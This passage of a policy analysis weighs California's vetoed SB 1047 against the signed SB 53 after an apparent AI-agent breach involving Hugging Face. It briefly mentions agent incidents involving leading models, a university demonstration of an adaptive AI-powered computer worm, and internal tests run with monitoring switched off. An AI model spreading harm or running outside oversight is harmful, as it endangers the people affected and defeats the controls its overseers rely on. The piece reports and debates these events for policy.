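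Wiener now says that events have proved the critics wrong. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, called the veto a mistake and told Mission Local that national security depends on planning for attacks before they come. Probability supports his argument, because a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in the next ten. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and a government that waited for proof of the danger would usually not get it until the disaster happened.

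Opponents of early rules can reply that the same arithmetic would justify almost any rule. If the absence of incidents can never count as evidence against a feared disaster, legislators can't tell real dangers from imaginary ones and may fix the wrong problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks.

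In his veto message, Newsom objected more specifically that a law focused on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The evidence since then is mixed. The worst agent incidents that companies have disclosed involved the leading developers' most capable models, which is consistent with the premise of Wiener's bill. But Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53, which Newsom signed, also covers only models above a size threshold, so the same objection applies to it.

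Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said after the Hugging Face breach that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna's reason is that regulation belongs at the federal level, with an institute that would oversee the kind of training behind the incident. His argument is about who should act and doesn't require waiting for more harm. Its weakness is that Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

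Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma. Developers publish their methods and report incidents, the state checks their claims, and the evidence shapes later rules. Newsom's office also says the law was meant to be updated as threats change. This compromise is sensible if the evidence arrives. In its first year, however, the law did not require a report of the most informative incident to date, and the public learned of it because two companies chose to disclose it. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

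Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have prevented it. A shutdown mechanism would have made little difference, because OpenAI was slow to notice what was happening but began stopping the tests once it understood. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, has more hope for mandatory audits. An auditor who asked which safeguards were running during internal tests could have found that the monitoring was off, without waiting for an incident.
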